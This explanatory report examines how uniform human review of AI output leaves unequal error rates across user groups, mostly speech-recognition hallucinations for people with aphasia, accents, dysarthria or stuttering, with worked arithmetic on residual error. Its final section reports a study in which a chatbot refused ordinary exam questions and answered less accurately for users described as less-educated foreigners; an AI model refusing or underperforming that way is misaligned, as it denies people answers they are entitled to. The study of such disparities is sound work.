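# Uniform human review and unequal AI error rates across user groups

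## Human review, error rates and user groups: the basic terms

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. Many organisations review uniformly, checking at the same rate or with the same attention whoever the output concerns. But the AI makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, and the groups with more mistakes include people with speech impairments, accents or unusual ways of writing. Working out how uniform review affects these differences takes both arithmetic and evidence, and both need a few terms with fixed meanings.

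### A clinic with an AI scribe

Suppose a clinic uses an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to each consultation and drafts the note. A speech recogniser turns the sound into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes the result as a draft for the clinician to review. The doctor reads each draft and signs it. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) warns that errors in the transcript compound in the note.

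One patient has aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and speaks with long pauses. These pauses can cause two kinds of transcription error. The software may treat a pause as the end of the turn and cut the patient off. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to assumptions about pause length that hold for typical adult conversation. The software may also fill the silence with invented words. In spring 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recorded segments through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for *Careless Whisper* (2024). When one speaker trailed off after "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" It invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from a control group. Silence or near-silence made up 41% of the aphasia group's recordings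 and 15% of the control group's. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that background noise in the pauses triggers the inventions, though within the aphasia group, segments with invented text were only slightly more silent than those without (42.4% against 40.6%).

By December 2023 OpenAI had fixed most of these cases, and Koenecke and colleagues found nothing comparable in competing products. However, *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reviews later research in which a newer Whisper model produced text for 40.3% of recordings in which nobody spoke. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers, including three from Nvidia, and all seven invented words. They deliberately chose difficult audio, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use.

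### Who is who

The clinic is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on real people. The company that built the scribe is the developer. The EU's AI Act makes the same distinction but calls the developer a provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. Elsayed (2026) notes in *Socio-Technical Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* that clinicians bear the legal responsibility for an accurate note, while vendors, the developers here, control the design and the model updates.

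A user group is a set of people who share a trait that may affect the AI's accuracy, such as an accent, a speech impairment or a first language. Members don't have to operate the software. For example, the patient with aphasia belongs to a user group despite never operating the scribe.

### Counting errors before and after review

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before any human check. It depends on the unit being counted and the standard for what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Counting errors instead of notes, the same audit yields 618 findings, or roughly 265 distinct errors once repeats are merged. When they replaced a strict checking instruction with a lenient one and changed nothing else,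 the share of suspected errors that counted as real rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A comparison between user groups is useful only if the same unit and standard apply to both.

For speech the usual unit is the word. The word error rate (WER) adds up the words that the recogniser substituted, inserted and deleted, and divides by the number of words actually spoken. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* works through a telephone utterance of 13 words with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion:

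$$\text{WER} = \frac{6+3+1}{13} = 76.9\%$$

Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. It also weights every word equally, which makes it a poor guide to hallucination, meaning fluent output with no basis in the input, such as a transcribed sentence that nobody spoke. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" can work out that the speaker said "orchestra violins", as Koenecke and colleagues observe, but an invented sentence can permanently change how that reader sees the speaker. Both errors may add the same amount to WER. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in utterances with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen.

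The catch rate is the share of errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the fabrication. That is a catch rate of 83%, measured on a single error. The catch rate for AI scribes in routine use is largely unknown. *From authoring to editing* criticizes deployment studies for recording time saved and burden relieved but not measuring whether physicians catch the errors.

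The catch rate probably depends on the kind of error. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a Dutch clinic reports that its scribe turned the drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". A doctor is likely to notice that, but an invented date reads smoothly, and *For the record* points out that finding an omission means recognising what is absent. If a patient's pauses lead the scribe to omit more than it does for other patients, a doctor who reads every note with the same care may still catch a smaller share of the errors in that patient's notes.

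Residual error is the error that remains after review, and it can be far below the original rate. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. If both figures are shares of notes, review removed these errors from about seven in eight of the notes that had them.

### Three ways to review everyone alike

The clinic checks every output with equal attention. Fox and colleagues call the signature on every note "the reassurance offered" for these products. But equal attention may still be less than full attention. Elsayed warns that when automated notes look good enough, time pressure leads people to read them less closely.

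A deployer with more outputs than its staff can read may sample all of them at the same rate. The share reviewed can be small. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Factories have long inspected goods by sampling. In an example from Minitab's *What is an average outgoing quality (AOQ) curve?*, an inspector samples 52 pens from a shipment of 5,000 in which 1.5% are defective, and a bad sample triggers inspection of the whole shipment. On average, 1.42% of the pens that leave are still defective. Most of that small improvement comes from the full inspections, since replacing only the bad pens among the 52 would leave about 1.48%. A clinic that samples notes from all its patients together has no separate batches to inspect in full after a bad sample, unless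 it first sorts the notes by user group.

The deployer can also use one confidence threshold for all users to decide which outputs a person reviews. A confidence score is the model's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Outputs above the threshold go through, and those below it go to a person, which is called deferral. The share that the model settles alone is called the coverage. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that curates data on ageing batteries, works this way. The amount of review can still differ between users under this uniform rule. If the scores drop wherever the model struggles, the patient with pauses gets more human attention than others. If the model is confidently wrong about that patient, its errors go through without the review they most need. There is also no reason to expect a single threshold to suit everyone. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation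 of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that it is generally not the cheapest policy when harms, review costs and reviewers' effectiveness vary.

The alternative to all of these is risk-stratified review, in which people concentrate on the outputs or users for which errors are more likely or more harmful. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* applies this approach to medical transcripts, with the aim of finding a signal staff can use to decide which ones to check first.

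### What equal review leaves behind

Suppose 12% of the scribe's notes are wrong for patients with long pauses. Of 1,000 such notes, 120 are wrong. If the clinic reviews a random half, about 60 of the wrong notes reach a reviewer; one who catches 80% of them corrects 48, and 72 remain, or 7.2%. In general, for a user group $g$,

$$\text{residual error}_g = e_g\,(1 - r_g d_g)$$

where $e_g$ is the error rate, $r_g$ the share reviewed and $d_g$ the catch rate. The formula assumes that reviewers add no mistakes of their own. It also needs care when a confidence threshold picks the cases, because the share of *errors* that reach a person then differs from the share of *outputs* that do, and $r_g$ has to be the share of errors.

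In this example, the error rate for all other patients is 4%, and both groups receive the same review. The figures are invented, but the pattern in the last column does not depend on them.

| Share reviewed | Catch rate | Long pauses | Other patients | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12% | 4% | 8 | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 11.04% | 3.68% | 7.36 | 3 |
| 50% | 80% | 7.2% | 2.4% | 4.8 | 3 |
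| 100% | 80% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 3 |

With equal $r$ and $d$, both error rates shrink by the same factor, $1 - rd$. The gap shrinks by that factor too, and the ratio stays where it was because the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e_A(1-rd)}{e_B(1-rd)} = \frac{e_A}{e_B}$$

Reviewing every single note does not change this. Only a reviewer who misses nothing would, by bringing both rates to zero.

Uniform review helps both groups here, and it helps patients with pauses more. Full review removes 9.6 wrong notes per hundred for them and 3.2 for everyone else. But their risk of a wrong note is three times the others' both before and after review. People can disagree about whether that matters when the rates are 2.4% and 0.8%, and the ratio depends on which outcome is counted. If we count correct notes instead of wrong ones, the groups go from 88 and 96 per hundred before review to 97.6 and 99.2 after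 it, which looks close to equality. A description of a disparity should therefore report both the gap and the ratio, along with the error rates they come from.

The constant ratio also depends on the doctor catching the same share of errors in both groups, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose the doctor catches 80% of the errors in most notes but only 60% in the notes of patients with pauses, because more of those errors are omissions. Full review then leaves error rates of 0.8% for most notes and 4.8% for those of patients with pauses. The gap halves, from 8 points to 4, but the ratio doubles, from 3 to 6. To make the two rates equal, the doctor would have to catch about 93% of the errors in the notes of patients with pauses, which would be hard to do while reading every note in the same way.

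Random sampling also leaves the error rate among unreviewed answers unchanged on average. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives this rate as the original rate multiplied by the share of errors not selected for review and divided by the share of answers left unreviewed. A random sample of 10% selects, on average, 10% of the errors, so the two shares are equal and cancel, and review doesn't help patients whose notes fall outside the sample.

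### Why the average looks fine

Suppose 2% of the clinic's notes are for patients with long pauses, and the error rate is 12% for those patients and 4% for everyone else. The overall error rate is then 4.16%. If the rate for patients with long pauses doubles to 24%, the overall rate rises only to 4.4%, and a manager watching that number would take the change for noise.

Real groups can be even smaller. Koenecke and colleagues put the incidence of aphasia at 0.06%. If speakers with aphasia supplied that share of Whisper's recordings, their higher hallucination rate would raise the overall rate from 1.2% to 1.2003%. Lin and colleagues report that an overall WER, the speech field's standard measure, can also hide large gaps between groups, and that small samples make errors concentrated in small groups harder to estimate. In a check of 356 notes, a group with 2% of the patients would supply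 about seven notes. At an error rate of 12%, fewer than one of those seven would be wrong on average.

Reading notes one at a time also doesn't reveal the pattern. A doctor can correct every mistake they notice in a patient's note without learning that patients who speak this way get three times as many. For an AI that scores job interviews, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists whether an individual applicant's score is adequate and how the system performs at group level as separate things to oversee.

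Three questions follow: how large are the disparities between user groups in practice, how should a deployer divide limited review among the groups, and can the deployer detect a disparity at all?

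## Error rates measured on recorded speech

The most direct way to measure a disparity is to test a recogniser on recordings that each come with a human transcript and a label for the speaker, such as an accent or a diagnosis. Researchers compare the recogniser's output with the human transcript and average the errors for each group. Each group's average is the $e_g$ in the formula above, the error rate before review.

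In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial recognisers on recorded speech. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, summarise the result as an error rate roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. After OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, Koenecke and a different team studied another kind of error, in which the transcript contains sentences that nobody spoke.

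### Invented sentences in 2023

Koenecke and colleagues took the recordings for *Careless Whisper* from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia talk about their lives, describe pictures and retell fairy tales. They used 13,140 segments, each about a sentence long, from 437 speakers. Of these segments, 5,335 came from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

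To find invented text, the researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed between runs, while text that matched the audio tended to stay the same. For example, one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl in the first run, and about sticks dipped in egg wash in the second. A program flagged segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. People checked the flagged segments and confirmed invented text in 187. The method misses any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rates are probably higher.

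Of the 187 segments, 92 came from speakers with aphasia and 95 from the control group, which gives the rates of 1.7% and 1.2%, a gap of half a percentage point and a ratio of 1.4. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time (p = 0.019). The groups also differed in age, education and other ways, so Koenecke and colleagues repeated the comparison on 6,046 segments from speakers matched on such traits. The rates in that comparison were 1.82% and 1.16% (p = 0.044).

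The two runs together produced 312 transcripts with invented text. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these harmful, or about one in every 220 of all transcripts. Some added violence, including one that inserted a "terror knife" and a number of killings into a speaker's description of a boy and an umbrella. Others made up names, family relationships or illnesses, or added phrases addressed to the reader, like those of a video presenter or a website.

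The aphasia group had 92 affected segments and would have had about 65 at the control group's rate, so the whole disparity consists of about 27 segments. An ordinary test of two proportions reproduces the p-value of 0.019, but it treats every segment as independent, and the segments came from 437 people, about 30 each. If a few speakers account for many of the affected segments, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The result is decent evidence that aphasia raised the rate in 2023, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, because even with full independence the counts fit any gap between about 0.1 and 0.9 percentage points.

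Koenecke and colleagues also used a logistic regression to test which features of a segment predict an invention. This method estimates how much each feature multiplies the odds of an invention when the other features stay fixed. The clearest predictors were the share of the segment without a voice and the number of words spoken. Aphasia itself was a weaker predictor, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1.

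It is tempting to conclude that pauses explain the gap, but the coefficients don't support that. Moving from the control group's average non-vocal share (15%) to the aphasia group's (41%) multiplies the odds by

$$e^{0.951 \times 0.26} \approx 1.28$$

Speakers with aphasia also said fewer words per segment, 12 against 16, and that multiplies the odds by

$$e^{-0.056 \times 4} \approx 0.80$$

The two effects nearly cancel, leaving the coefficient for aphasia itself, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.368} \approx 1.44$, almost exactly the raw ratio between the groups. That coefficient is statistically significant at the 5% level in five of six alternative versions of the regression.

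Koenecke and colleagues also matched 2,352 segments on speaking speed and non-vocal share as well as on the speakers' traits, and the aphasia group still had more inventions (p = 0.0038). They report the rates as 0.02% and 0.006%, but these must be proportions (2% and 0.6%), because 0.02% of 2,352 segments is less than one segment. Something in aphasic speech besides the amount of silence seems to contribute to these inventions.

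Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable on the 187 segments, but Whisper had failed on all of those segments. Such failures are often specific to one model, so a rival could score zero on Whisper's failures and still have many of its own elsewhere. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes clips selected because Whisper large-v3 got stuck repeating text on them. Turbo, a closely related version, did so on only 17.2% of the same clips. The seven recognisers that Barański and colleagues tested for *HALAS* invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of its difficult utterances.

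In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through it again. Twelve of the transcripts still contained invented text, nine of the 92 from speakers with aphasia (9.8%) and three of the 95 from the control group (3.2%). The rate was about three times as high for speakers with aphasia, but with twelve cases the difference could easily be due to chance. If the updates had worked equally well for both groups, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

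Retesting old failures also can't reveal new ones, so Koenecke and colleagues reran a random 250 of the original segments. They found one new case of invented text, in the transcript of a speaker with aphasia. That is a rate of 0.4%, but the result is also compatible with a true rate of 2%.

### How silence turns into text

A recogniser like Whisper produces its transcript piece by piece. Each piece depends on the sound and on which words usually follow those already written. When the sound contains no speech, the output depends only on these word patterns, so the recogniser produces phrases that were common in its training data.

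*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on about 301,000 clips of animals, machines, weather, static and silence. As mentioned earlier, the model wrote text for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of everything it wrote, and it also credited subtitles to the volunteers of a captioning website. The paper attributes these phrases to training on video transcripts.

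Length mattered more than the kind of sound. Whisper produced text for 52.1% of one-second clips, 11.6% of ten-second clips and 62.3% of thirty-second clips, and cutting the same sound to a different length usually changed the text. Barański and colleagues then took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added noise or other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected inventions or loops in 0.3% of transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty seconds. Across all lengths, the rate was 17.1% for pure silence and 21.1% for other sounds. In AphasiaBank, the average segment contained 6.8 seconds without a voice for speakers with aphasia and 1.3 seconds for the control group. These durations correspond to different error rates in the experiment, although the experiment added sound only before or after speech, while the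 AphasiaBank speakers also paused within sentences.

A voice activity detector, a small program that finds the speech in a recording, is an easy remedy for this part of the problem. When Barański and colleagues used a good one to cut out everything else before transcription, detected inventions fell from 21.3% to 0.2%.

Deleting the stock phrases afterwards is riskier, because people do say "thank you". *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* reports that a blocklist of these phrases works only if the clip has already been identified as blank. In its test of 4,421 real-world clips without speech, every OpenAI version of Whisper produced words for every clip. A variant called Malaysian-turbo-v3 did so for 8.5%, so the error is not inherent in Whisper's design.

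Word error rate (WER) hides much of the text that models invent. WER divides by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when nobody speaks, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* instead counts how often the model wrote anything. When somebody does speak, a high WER is still a poor way to find invented text, because in *HALAS* the WERs of utterances with and without it overlap heavily.

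Long invented passages cause the opposite problem, because a few of them can dominate an average. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* compares versions of the model by character error rate, which is WER calculated on letters instead of words. The average tripled between versions while the median barely changed, because a few percent of the transcripts were more than twice as long as what the speaker had said.

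### Accents and ethnicity

A few runaway transcripts also make the largest recent comparison of accents harder to interpret. In that study, Ginjala and colleagues ran about 43,000 English utterances through nine models. Some came from Common Voice, a collection in which volunteers read sentences and describe their own accents. The rest came from Fair-Speech, in which Americans of different ethnicities all read the same prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain differences in error.

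The nine models belong to three generations. The oldest, Wav2Vec2, turns sound into letters without a language model. Whisper learned which wording is likely from the transcripts it was trained on. The newest models pass the sound to a large language model already trained on huge amounts of text. Ginjala and colleagues wanted to know whether using a large language model would make recognition less accurate for people whose speech differs from standard written English.

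The table gives their results for seven of the nine. The insertion rate is the number of inserted words per hundred words spoken.

| Model | WER, Black / white | WER, Indian / US accent | Insertions, Indian / US accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.6% / 26.3% | 25.2% / 16.4% | 1.79% / 1.88% |
| Whisper-small | 18.6% / 10.5% | 17.6% / 11.5% | 3.22% / 1.93% |
| Whisper-medium | 12.4% / 9.8% | 13.2% / 8.8% | 1.53% / 1.30% |
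| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% / 9.4% | 19.0% / 7.5% | 9.62% / 0.96% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% / 2.8% | 7.8% / 5.8% | 0.68% / 0.57% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% / 4.9% | 7.2% / 5.8% | 0.72% / 0.72% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% / 7.6% | 12.9% / 10.6% | 3.07% / 1.74% |

The 9.62% for Whisper-large-v3 stands out. The model is the largest of the three Whisper models and the best of them on most speakers, yet it inserted ten times as many words for Indian accents as for US ones, and its WER for Indian accents was worse than the small model's. Its rate of substituted words was the lowest of the three, but the 495 words it added to 511 utterances pushed its WER above the small model's.

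Of those 495 words, Ginjala and colleagues classed 213 as repetition, as in "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and 236 as function words such as "the" and "of", some of which may also belong to repeated phrases. Only 46 were other words, about as many as the medium model inserted (49). This matters for human review because anyone who reads the transcript will notice repeated phrases, while an invented sentence about someone's medication is much easier to miss.

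The comparison between the large and small models is also shaky. The 511 utterances contain only 5,154 words, and each Whisper transcript could run to 440 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so one or two runaway transcripts could account for most of the difference. Ginjala and colleagues estimated how much the 19.0% would vary with a different sample of utterances. Their 95% interval runs from 9.46% to 43.53%, and its lower end is below the medium model's WER. The safest reading is that large-v3 occasionally fails badly on Indian-accented speech. It would take many more recordings to establish how often this happens and whether it happens more often than with the small model.

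The 9.62% and the 1.7% for aphasia also measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that accents are the bigger problem. The 1.7%, from Koenecke and colleagues, counts segments that contain invented text, while the 9.62%, from Ginjala and colleagues, counts added words. A single 200-word loop would affect only 0.2% of the 511 utterances but would add 3.9 percentage points to the insertion rate.

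Most of the newest models do far better. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Canary-Qwen insert less than one word per hundred when transcribing Indian accents, nearly the same rate as for US accents. Granite-Speech-8B is the only exception among the newest models in the table. Repetitions made up 70% of its insertions for Indian accents. Ginjala and colleagues suspect the cause is how Granite compresses the audio before the language model receives it.

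Among ethnic groups, all nine models had their highest WER for Black speakers, even though everyone read the same sentences. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has the lowest error rate of the nine for Black speakers, but that rate is 3.0 times its rate for white speakers, one of the widest ratios, because its error rate for white speakers is so low. Whisper-large-v3 has nearly equal rates, 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers. A deployer that chose its recogniser by the ratio would pick Whisper, and its Black users would get more errors than with Qwen.

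They also degraded the recordings by adding noise, echo, gaps and silence. Inserting silence equal to a quarter of each utterance's length more than quadrupled Whisper-small's WER for African accents but barely changed it for Canadian accents. The ratio between the worst and best accents' WERs rose from 3.2 to 15. However, the African-accent group has only 51 clips, and the effect almost vanished with more silence.

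Adding silence equal to 75% of the utterance's length lowered Whisper-large-v3's WER for Indian accents from 19.2% to 14.5%, but raised it from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. So silence can widen a gap between accents, but which accent's error rate rises depends on the model and the length of the silence. Silence hardly affected Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, but background noise raised its WER for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3% without raising it for Canadian accents.

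### Dysarthria, stuttering and dementia

The largest gaps appear with dysarthria, a group of motor speech disorders that make speech slurred, slow or imprecise. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2026) tested eight commercial services in September 2025 on eight speakers with dysarthria from cerebral palsy or ALS. For mild dysarthria, the best services had a word error rate (WER) of 1% to 2%, as low as for typical speech. The range was 18% to 32% for moderate dysarthria and 52% to 69% for severe dysarthria.

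Deepgram's medical version of its recogniser did slightly worse than the standard version on moderate dysarthria and the same on severe dysarthria. WER also does not clearly distinguish some kinds of failure. OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes returned text in another language for severely dysarthric English, and instructing it to transcribe word for word in English cut its WER from 60.1% to 52.9%. Deepgram's two services returned nothing for 14 severely dysarthric utterances. This is perhaps the least dangerous of these failures, because a reviewer who sees an empty transcript knows that something went wrong.

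The mild group had only two speakers and the severe group only four, so the group averages are a poor guide to any particular patient's error rate. Among the four severe speakers, the average word error rate across services ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%.

In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 recent systems on a far larger set of 11,218 recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome. The best system, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate (WER) of 13.4%, and error again rose steeply with the severity of the dysarthria.

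In ten models that accept written instructions, adding the patient's diagnosis and a clinician's description of their speech, as a clinic might think to do, made little difference or raised the error rate. In two models, another patient's details worked about as well as the correct ones. Further training on dysarthric speech worked much better, cutting one model's WER from 13.9% to 6.7% on speakers who were not in the training data. The developer can do this training, but a deployer that buys a finished product usually can't.

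The disparity between stuttered and fluent speech shrank in less than a year between two versions of Whisper. For *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, transcribed 2,621 three-second podcast clips by hand and compared the two versions. Large-v2, released in December 2022, invented text in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. Large-v3, released less than a year later, did so in 2.9% and 0.9%. The gap fell from almost 11 percentage points to 2, but the ratio only fell from about four to about three. Both versions invented text most often in clips with repeated sounds, such as "j-j-just" (22.6% for large-v2 and 6.9% for large-v3).

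The kind of text the models invented also changed. Large-v2 often added blocks of unrelated text or a stray "bye bye", while Large-v3 tended to add one or two words that completed the sentence. These additions are smaller errors, but a reviewer is probably less likely to notice them. Both versions sometimes transcribed a stuttered sound as animal noises such as "oink oink oink", which insults the speaker in a way that counting wrong words doesn't measure.

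WER on the same clips changed much less. Measured against a transcript without the stuttered repetitions, it fell from 48.9% to 42.0% for stuttered speech and stayed at 23% for fluent speech. WER alone would not have revealed the drop of almost four fifths in invented text. The right transcript is also open to question, because some people who stutter want their repetitions included and others do not. Large-v3 was worse than its predecessor at transcribing repeated words as spoken.

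*Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller Whisper models on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. The word error rate averaged about 32% for people with dementia, 14% for people with mild cognitive impairment and 12% for people without cognitive impairment. The difference between the last two groups was not significant. The larger of the two models made fewer errors for every group, and the reduction was greatest for people with dementia.

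In these recordings, people with dementia paused less than the others, and fewer pauses were associated with more errors, which contradicts the simple explanation that pauses cause errors. Cohn and colleagues suggest that the task explains this, because a speaker has to pause after saying "Alexa" and people with dementia may have done so less clearly. Quiet speech and an unsteady voice were also associated with more errors.

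The number of hesitations doesn't predict a speaker's error rate well either. Wormald and Harrington (2026), in *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, studied five minutes of ordinary conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. They used CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper designed to transcribe hesitations. The man with the most disfluencies, 111 in five minutes, had an average number of errors. Most of his disfluencies were "uh" and "um", and the software got 93% of those right across the group. It got only 30% to 56% of broken-off and repeated words right.

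The transcript with the highest word error rate, 32%, was of a man who often broke off words, spoke fast and articulated loosely. Another man had about as many word-level disfluencies but an ordinary number of errors. No single feature predicted errors across the thirteen speakers, so pauses or disfluency counts may be unreliable for deciding which outputs a person should check.

WER among these thirteen men ranged from 3% to 32%, a wider spread than most of the gaps between groups reported above. Nine of them had rates between 6% and 8.5%. All thirteen would be labelled "young British men with a non-standard accent", and a deployer could have inferred very little from that label about which of them needed help.

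### Whether newer systems close the gaps

Large-v3's progress on stuttering suggests that waiting for the next version may be enough. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on accents. They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the systems' developers had not used in their published tests. In each set, they compared a standard accent (American or southern British) with the accent that had the highest average WER.

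The average gap over the period ranged from 9 points (Irish against southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese against American English). The gap shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the best system for Vietnamese-accented speakers still left a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap between Irish and southern British speakers narrowed for years, then grew with each of the last few releases until it was back at its average for the period.

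Setbacks between systems were also larger for minority accents. On one set of short sentences, the average setback was 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for Americans. Metzger and colleagues trace this to what developers test. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations described in the developers' reports took accent diversity into account. Developers find out before release if a new model gets worse at American English, but they may never find out if it gets worse at Nkore-accented English.

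Some of this pessimism comes from the study's design. The 16 systems come from eight organisations with different aims, so a "setback" often means that one organisation's new model did worse than another's older one. The worst setback, a jump of 65 points, came from a Meta model meant to cover more than a thousand languages, and few deployers would have switched to it for English. Sixteen systems are also too few to detect a slow improvement. A rank correlation across them has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so the six non-significant trends do not show that the gaps stayed the same. The study does establish that progress is uneven enough for an upgrade to make a deployer's results worse.

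### Limits of recorded speech

Most of these recordings are of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation, so the measured gaps are probably smaller than those in actual use. Metzger and colleagues found that even some of the latest systems had a gap of about 10 points on scripted sentences and about 20 on unscripted speech. The recordings were also often made with good microphones, such as the headsets used for Alsayegh and Masood's recordings. Lin and colleagues note that telephone compression degrades women's voices more than men's, a disparity that a test on clean audio would not reveal. Measuring errors in a scribe's finished notes requires other tests, such as simulated consultations.

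Measured error rates often leave out the people who are hardest to transcribe. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe cognitive impairment, some of whom could not read the commands in full. They also mention two participants with dementia who rarely managed to say the word that wakes the device. A voice assistant fails completely for these people, and the 32% does not include them.

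Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the groups overlap. In Fair-Speech, native English speakers had a higher WER than speakers of most other first languages. With Whisper-large-v3, their WER was 8.2%, against 3.8% for native Mandarin speakers. Ginjala and colleagues explain that the native English speakers in that collection are disproportionately Black or Native American. A deployer that compared users by first language alone would have concluded that non-native speakers need less help.

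The human transcripts can also favor the software. Wormald and Harrington made theirs by correcting the software's own output over several rounds. This saves time, but correctors may miss an error that reads well, and it is then counted as correct. The newest models may have a further advantage, because the sentences in Common Voice come from Wikipedia, which their language models were probably trained on. Ginjala and colleagues doubt that this explains much, since the models kept their lead when parts of the audio were blanked out.

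Finally, software changes faster than research. The 1.7% for aphasia is for Whisper as it was in the spring of 2023, and the newest system in the comparison of generations dates from November 2025. Anyone can download Whisper's models and keep running them for years, so a deployer may still have a disparity that the developer has reduced in later versions. In online services, a disparity can also grow without notice. Alsayegh and Masood date their results to 17 and 18 September 2025 and warn that providers revise such services without guaranteeing that a version stays the same.

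## Experiments that vary who asks a chatbot and how they write

Recordings from two groups of speakers differ in many ways at once, so a gap in error rates often has several possible causes. With text, researchers can avoid this problem by sending a chatbot the same question twice and changing only the description of the user or the way the question is written. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

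Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt (the text a user sends) can get different answers. A careful experiment therefore also repeats the unchanged prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

### Biographies placed before the question

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) gave three chatbots multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country. The questions were 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. As a control, each model also answered every question without a biography.

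In one comparison, each country's biographies had very similar wording and the same hobbies, and differed only in education. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | US, high education | Iran, high education | US, low education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 77.4% | 74.1% | 66.2% |
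| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 48.4% | 45.7% | 50.1% |

Claude's SciQ scores show that auditing one user trait at a time can miss almost all of an accuracy gap that appears when traits are combined. Claude's accuracy was 2.4 points lower for the American user with little education than for the educated American, and no lower for the educated Iranian. If the two effects added up, its accuracy for the Iranian user with little education would have been about 92%. It was 69.3%, an error rate of 30.7%, compared with 5.9% for the educated American.

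Many of these failures were refusals. Claude refused to answer 10.9% of questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography and between 3.0% and 3.8% for Americans and educated foreigners. GPT-4 almost never refused, and Llama 3 refused at most 2% of questions for any type of user.

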